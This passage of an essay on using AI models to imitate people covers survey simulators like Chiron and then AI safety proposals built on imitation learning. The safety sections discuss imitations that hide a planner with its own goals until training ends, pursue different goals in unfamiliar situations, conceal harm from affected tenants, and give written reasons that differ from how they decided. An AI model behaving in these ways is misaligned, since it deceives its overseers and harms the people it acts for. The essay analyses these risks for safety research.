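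Ye and colleagues trained a model called Chiron partly to reproduce the spread of people's answers. Individual responses are rarely public, so they generated artificial respondents whose answers matched the published averages and standard deviations. On 25 effects from experiments held out of training, Chiron's average error in Cohen's d was 0.224, compared with 1.254 to 3.895 for leading general models. This is a big improvement, but 0.224 is still as large as many effects that social scientists study. It is also evidence only that Chiron's outputs are closer to people's, not that it produces them by the same process.

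A stronger safeguard is to collect some human data in every study. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, analyse methods that combine a small human sample with a large number of predictions. In the simplest version,

estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (real response − prediction) for the people tested

If the people tested are a random sample of the group, the second term cancels the model's bias on average, however bad the model is. The clinic could phone a random sample of patients, find that they miss about 17% of appointments, and lower the prediction of 27.4% by about 10 points. The sample has to cover appointments after the change, because the predictor was right about the old records and a correction based on them would be zero.

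The correction removes bias, but the model saves money only if it predicts which individuals will respond differently. With the best weighting and a very large number of predictions, the variance of the estimate falls to

(1 − ρ²) × variance from the human sample alone

where ρ is the correlation between predictions and real responses within a condition. A ρ of 0.5 is worth a third more participants, and a ρ of 0.2 only about 4% more. The clinic's predictor gives everyone who gets a call the same 27.4%, so it adds nothing to the human sample. The weak results for personas in Psych-201 suggest that a model given only demographic facts may not add much either.

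Researchers can take further precautions before they collect human data. Schlegelmilch and Dome recommend holding out whole conditions at the edge of the range and checking whether predictions for the same cases stay stable when the training data change. Bickley warns that companies can alter or withdraw their models without notice, which makes results hard to repeat. A model that researchers can download and keep is safer. Even with these precautions, if researchers pilot experiments on a model and run only those it predicts will work, they will seldom find out where its predictions about people are wrong.

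A predictor that works differently from people can help explain their behaviour, though the explanation still requires evidence about people's own mechanism. Trott, Michaelov and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*, propose using language models to measure how far the statistics of words alone predict people's responses. Suppose a psychologist claims that readers understand a certain kind of sentence by imagining the scene. If a model trained only on text shows the same pattern of responses as people, the pattern is not good evidence that readers imagine the scene, although they may still do so. If the pattern remains in people's responses after the psychologist allows for the model's predictions, the claim has passed a meaningful test.

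## Imitations of a person in mind emulation and AI safety proposals

One proposal would have a neural network make decisions in place of a trusted person. Engineers would record what the person does in many situations and train the network to predict it. The network would then take each action with the probability it predicts that the person would take it. It could run faster than a human brain, or in thousands of copies, so it could supply far more of the person's work and judgement than they could themselves.

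In *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), calls the simplest version a "copycat", a machine that does what a person would do in its situation. Because it isn't obvious what it means for a person to be in a computer's situation, Christiano suggests having the person operate the machine by remote control, so that their recorded actions have the same format as the machine's. A copycat is attractive because it "never does anything you wouldn't do", which would rule out most imagined AI catastrophes. But this depends on what the network does in situations missing from the record.

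These proposals rest mostly on arguments, and the best available tests of those arguments come from simulated systems.

### Predicting a person and scanning a brain

In whole brain emulation, researchers would scan a brain to find which neurons connect and how strongly, then simulate the result. The scan would copy part of the brain's mechanism, although the simulation would also need rules for how each neuron responds and changes with experience. An imitation trained on behaviour copies none of the brain's mechanism and instead uses whatever mechanism training produced.

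*Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) describes a crude imitation of a person that anyone can already make. The person lists facts about themselves, starting with those that best predict their behaviour, and gives the list to a language model with instructions to imitate them. They then correct the model's answers and revise the list. The term "sideloading" comes from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, in which a dying man adjusts a model of himself until nobody can tell the two apart.

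After about a month's work, Turchin estimated that his sideload got 70% of the facts about his life right. He gave it 20% for style and personality, and "near zero" for original ideas. He was rating his own model, and newer language models would probably do better. Facts probably scored highest because the prompt contains them. Original ideas depend on how he thinks, which a list of facts hardly describes.

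### The case for imitation

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitation of a person would probably not cause human extinction. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had it. A network that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person, and training pushes networks towards accurate imitation.

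Cohen and Hutter then answer six objections. The one closest to divergence comes from David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, which points out that a network trained on human decisions should learn something like human planning. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the argument, "achieve this goal as well as possible" is often simpler to describe than "achieve it as a human would", so a network that favours simple solutions might become a much more ruthless planner than the person. They reply that the record of human behaviour would rule this out, because even very careful human work looks nothing like seizing the world's resources to make sure of a result. A network that planned like a human in most situations and perfectly in a few would also be more complicated than one that always planned like a human.

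Another objection is that the network might contain a planner with goals of its own, which imitates the person only until training ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training this planner would only approve the output of the part that predicts the person. A constant "yes" would work just as well, so training should gradually remove the planner. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, and that it is more complicated if the two parts share parameters.

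Cohen and Hutter's case is strongest on extinction, because the record contains plenty of evidence that ordinary people don't want everyone dead. Their premise about control is weaker. Nobody has taken over the world partly because nobody could, and a thousand fast copies would have options that no one in the record had. Cohen and Hutter also don't claim that the imitation would make every decision as the person would.

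In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth argues that a more capable system can be aligned with a less capable one, because a fast emulation of someone's brain would usually care at least a little about the original. He suspects that emulation is essentially the only way to achieve this, and that an AI that served someone very well would have to contain something close to an emulation of them. Without a brain scanner, the AI would have to build the emulation gradually by observing the person, and meanwhile act on its best guess about what they want. Wyeth doesn't think this will happen by default. He suspects that imitation with very large networks is currently unsafe, and claims only that some safe method should exist.

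Choice experiments give little support to the idea that a good model of someone's preferences must become an emulation of that person. Someone who follows the most reliable expert can make the same choices as someone who adds up weighted opinions, so a model can predict every choice correctly without identifying which process the person used.

*A theory of neural emulators* (Mitelut, 2024) describes models trained to predict an animal's brain activity and behaviour together, which gives them more to learn from than behaviour alone. Mitelut conjectures that with enough detailed data, an emulator could become functionally indistinguishable from the animal, including its conscious states, even if nobody understood how either worked. He estimates that researchers could collect enough data in practice. Recording from 128 sites in each of 15 rodents, 1,000 times a second for two years, would yield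 about 120 trillion measurements, roughly his estimate of the amount of text used to train GPT-4.

Mitelut's central argument is that if two brain states are together sufficient for an experience, it will occur whether other neurons or an electrode produced them. Surgeons can indeed cause emotions, images or a desire to act by stimulating the brains of awake patients. But those patients' brains are still in the two states, whereas an emulator has numbers that predict them. Mitelut adds that an accurate emulator must contain dynamics similar to the brain's. The models fitted to 5% of a simulated chain of neurons are a counterexample, since they reproduced the recordings very well with a line attractor that the chain didn't have. Recording from 128 sites would sample a far smaller fraction of a rodent's brain.

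### A decision the person never faced

People would most want to use an imitation in situations that the original person never faced, such as working at great speed, using new powers or answering new moral questions. These are also the situations where matching the person's past behaviour constrains the network least.

Suppose Ruth has spent 20 years deciding which building projects her town should allow. She approves a project if its benefits outweigh its harm. In this town, anyone a project would harm hears about it and objects within a week. A network could predict her decisions perfectly by weighing benefits against objections, without estimating harm. Harm and objections always go together in the record, so the network would also pass any test on decisions held out of training.

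A national government then runs the network at a thousand times human speed, so it gets through a week's work in about ten minutes, before anyone has time to object. Ruth would still consider the harm, but the network receives no objections and approves every project with any benefit.

The network may have learned to treat objections as evidence of harm. If so, its mistake is one of judgement, and telling it that a project will leave 300 tenants without heating should change its decision. But it may instead have learned to give weight to the objections themselves, in which case its values would differ from Ruth's. The news about the heating would then make no difference, and the network would prefer a plan that kept the tenants from finding out. Ruth's decisions can't show which of these the network has learned, because she never dealt with people who suffered harm and said nothing.

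Her written reasons may not help either. The network could learn to write that it was worried about the tenants and still decide by counting objections, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 but added in another way.

New moral questions are harder still. Ruth may have no settled view on how much weight to give people who will be born in 200 years, and her answer would depend on months of reading, arguing and changing her mind. Wyeth accepts that the network would have to imitate a person who keeps learning, and that there is no theory of how to do this. Even a record of Ruth's whole life might contain only a few changes in her moral views, which would give the network very little to learn from.

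At a thousand times human speed, the network would also do a thousand years of thinking in a year, and its views could drift away from Ruth's. A scanned brain could drift too, and Wyeth expects an upload to do so unless someone takes steps to prevent it. But an accurate scan would change its mind in roughly the way Ruth does, while an imitation could change quite differently.

### Why more data may not rule out the wrong mechanism

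Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, give a related problem a precise form. They consider an ideal predictor that takes into account every computer program that could have produced the record. It starts by giving a program that is b bits long a weight of 2^−b, so it favours simple explanations. Now take a program that predicts Ruth well. There is a second program that makes the same predictions until some new kind of event occurs, such as a decision that nobody has had time to object to, and then pursues a different goal. If this addition takes Δ bits,

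weight of second program / weight of first program = 2^−Δ

For a Δ of 20, the ratio is about one in a million. The two programs make identical predictions until the event, so earlier data cannot change the ratio. More data still helps by making some events familiar, but Cohen and colleagues prove that simple new events become rarer extremely slowly.

A weight of one in a million may not matter much if the network only acts on its predictions. The paper is about what happens when developers then train the imitation with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good results and penalising it for moving too far from its original probabilities. As in the retaliation example, this multiplies an action's odds by exp(reward advantage / β). If Ruth would never do something, a perfect imitation gives it a probability of zero, and no reward can raise that. An imitation that can't rule it out might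 give it 0.1%, which a reward advantage of 10β would raise to about 96%.

Neural networks aren't ideal predictors, so the team also tested the idea on the language model Mixtral. Mixtral tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and further training with rewards exploited this. The team describes the result as bad but not catastrophic.

Large-scale use can cause trouble even without rewards, because the usual training loss barely penalises a network for giving a small probability to an action the person would never take. A probability of one in a million raises the loss by only 0.000001, but a thousand copies that each made a thousand decisions a day would together take that action about once a day.

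### Adding brain recordings

Wyeth proposes adding recordings of the person's brain activity to the input, which removes one reason for the network to use a different process. But the network might then detect that the person has already made a choice, so he would provide older and older recordings as training went on. He would also start with an untrained network instead of a large language model, so that the imitation probably wouldn't begin much more capable than the person.

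With the older recordings, the network has to estimate probabilities again, because what Ruth's brain was doing an hour ago doesn't determine her next decision. The finished imitation would also have to work from older recordings, because Ruth's brain can't supply new ones at a thousand times its normal speed.

The essay *WBE and DRL* suggests a more modest use of brain data. For example, recordings of where drivers look could teach a network which parts of a road scene matter. The aim is to capture what human brains have in common rather than to copy a particular person.

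In the simulated systems, recordings of internal activity were often not enough to recover the mechanism. The best program fitted to the simulated zebrafish had false connections, and models of the simulated nerve cell had the wrong speeds for its gates. A wiring diagram and data from stimulating the circuit did help. A wiring diagram of Ruth's brain would be a large part of what a scan provides, so the remedy looks most promising where it is most like scanning.

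Recordings of Ruth's brain also wouldn't automatically solve the problem with objections. Her brain may well respond differently to harm and to objections, but the two always occur together in the town's record, so a network could use either to predict the activity. Researchers would have to record her while she considered cases in which people were harmed but didn't object.

### Keeping to familiar tasks

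Another reply is to use the imitation only for the kind of work that the record covers. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, offer a flexible version in which the imitation can ask the person what to do. They prove an upper limit on the probability of an event with the imitation in charge, if that event would have been unlikely with the person in charge throughout. The imitation also quickly comes to ask less often. Cohen and colleagues show that basing reward training on an imitation of this kind would in theory avoid the problem they found. But the ideal version takes too much computation to run, so they couldn't test it.

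A trained network would have to recognise when a situation was new, which may be difficult. In Ruth's case, an application with no objections might look especially easy. A few detours made the taxi network trained on shortest routes fail on many journeys, although all the streets were familiar. An imitation can also create unfamiliar situations, as Centaur did when it played from its own earlier choices.

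Asking for help also removes much of the network's speed advantage. If Ruth takes ten minutes to answer a question, a network that runs a thousand times faster than she does waits the equivalent of about a week.

People may want an imitation to do more than familiar tasks. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says there is no reason to expect a pure imitation to become more capable than the people it learned from. It suggests using a model to predict what people who don't yet exist might produce under certain conditions. This could yield more advanced work, but it relies on predictions even further from recorded behaviour.

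### Faithful copying and acceptable behaviour

One could also require only that the network behave well, even if it doesn't copy the person. Cohen and Hutter's argument is of this kind, since a network could differ from Ruth in many ways without threatening humanity.

Christiano gives an example in which the most faithful imitation is useless. A person stacks some blocks in three seconds on 95% of attempts and knocks them over on the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but can knock them over just as the person does. Suppose we score the robot by its KL divergence from the person, averaged over the robot's actions. If the robot always fails, the score is log(1/0.05), or about 3. If it ever stacks the blocks slowly, the score is infinite, because the person never does that. The best imitation by this measure therefore fails every time, even though everyone wants the robot to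 stack the blocks slowly.

A faithful copy of the wrong person could also be dangerous. A reader of Wyeth's essay objected that some people would do terrible things with this much power, and that copying their values perfectly would make matters worse. Wyeth's answer is to emulate many people, who could keep one another in check.

The simulated systems give some support to judging a network by its behaviour. The network that continued ellipses forecast orbits better than the Newtonian one, so a different mechanism can be an advantage within the training range. Developers can also influence how a network behaves outside that range. Extra examples changed how the networks trained on strings of a's and b's handled unfamiliar openings, without affecting their loss on ordinary strings. Ruth's employers could similarly add cases in which a project harms people who don't object.

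To do this, they have to foresee the new situation and know the right decision. Sometimes they can check the network's answer without knowing how the network found it, as with a mathematical proof. They often can't check the answer to a new moral question, and they may have wanted an imitation of Ruth because they trusted her judgement more than their own. In that case, it matters a great deal whether the network reaches its answers the way she would.

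### Whether an imitation has experiences

Turchin and Sitelew presume that sideloads aren't conscious, but still list possible suffering among their ethical concerns. Mitelut thinks a sufficiently precise model of a brain probably would be conscious. Matching a person's outputs can't settle whether a model is conscious, because a network trained to predict Ruth will say it is tired whenever she would, whether or not it feels anything.

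If experience depends on the steps a system carries out, an imitation could match everything Ruth says and still lack her experiences, or have different ones. An accurate simulation of her scanned brain would then be more likely to have her experiences. If experience depends on living tissue, neither the imitation nor the simulation would have any. Researchers could look inside an imitation for the steps that a particular theory of consciousness requires, but they would learn about its experiences only to the extent that the theory was correct.
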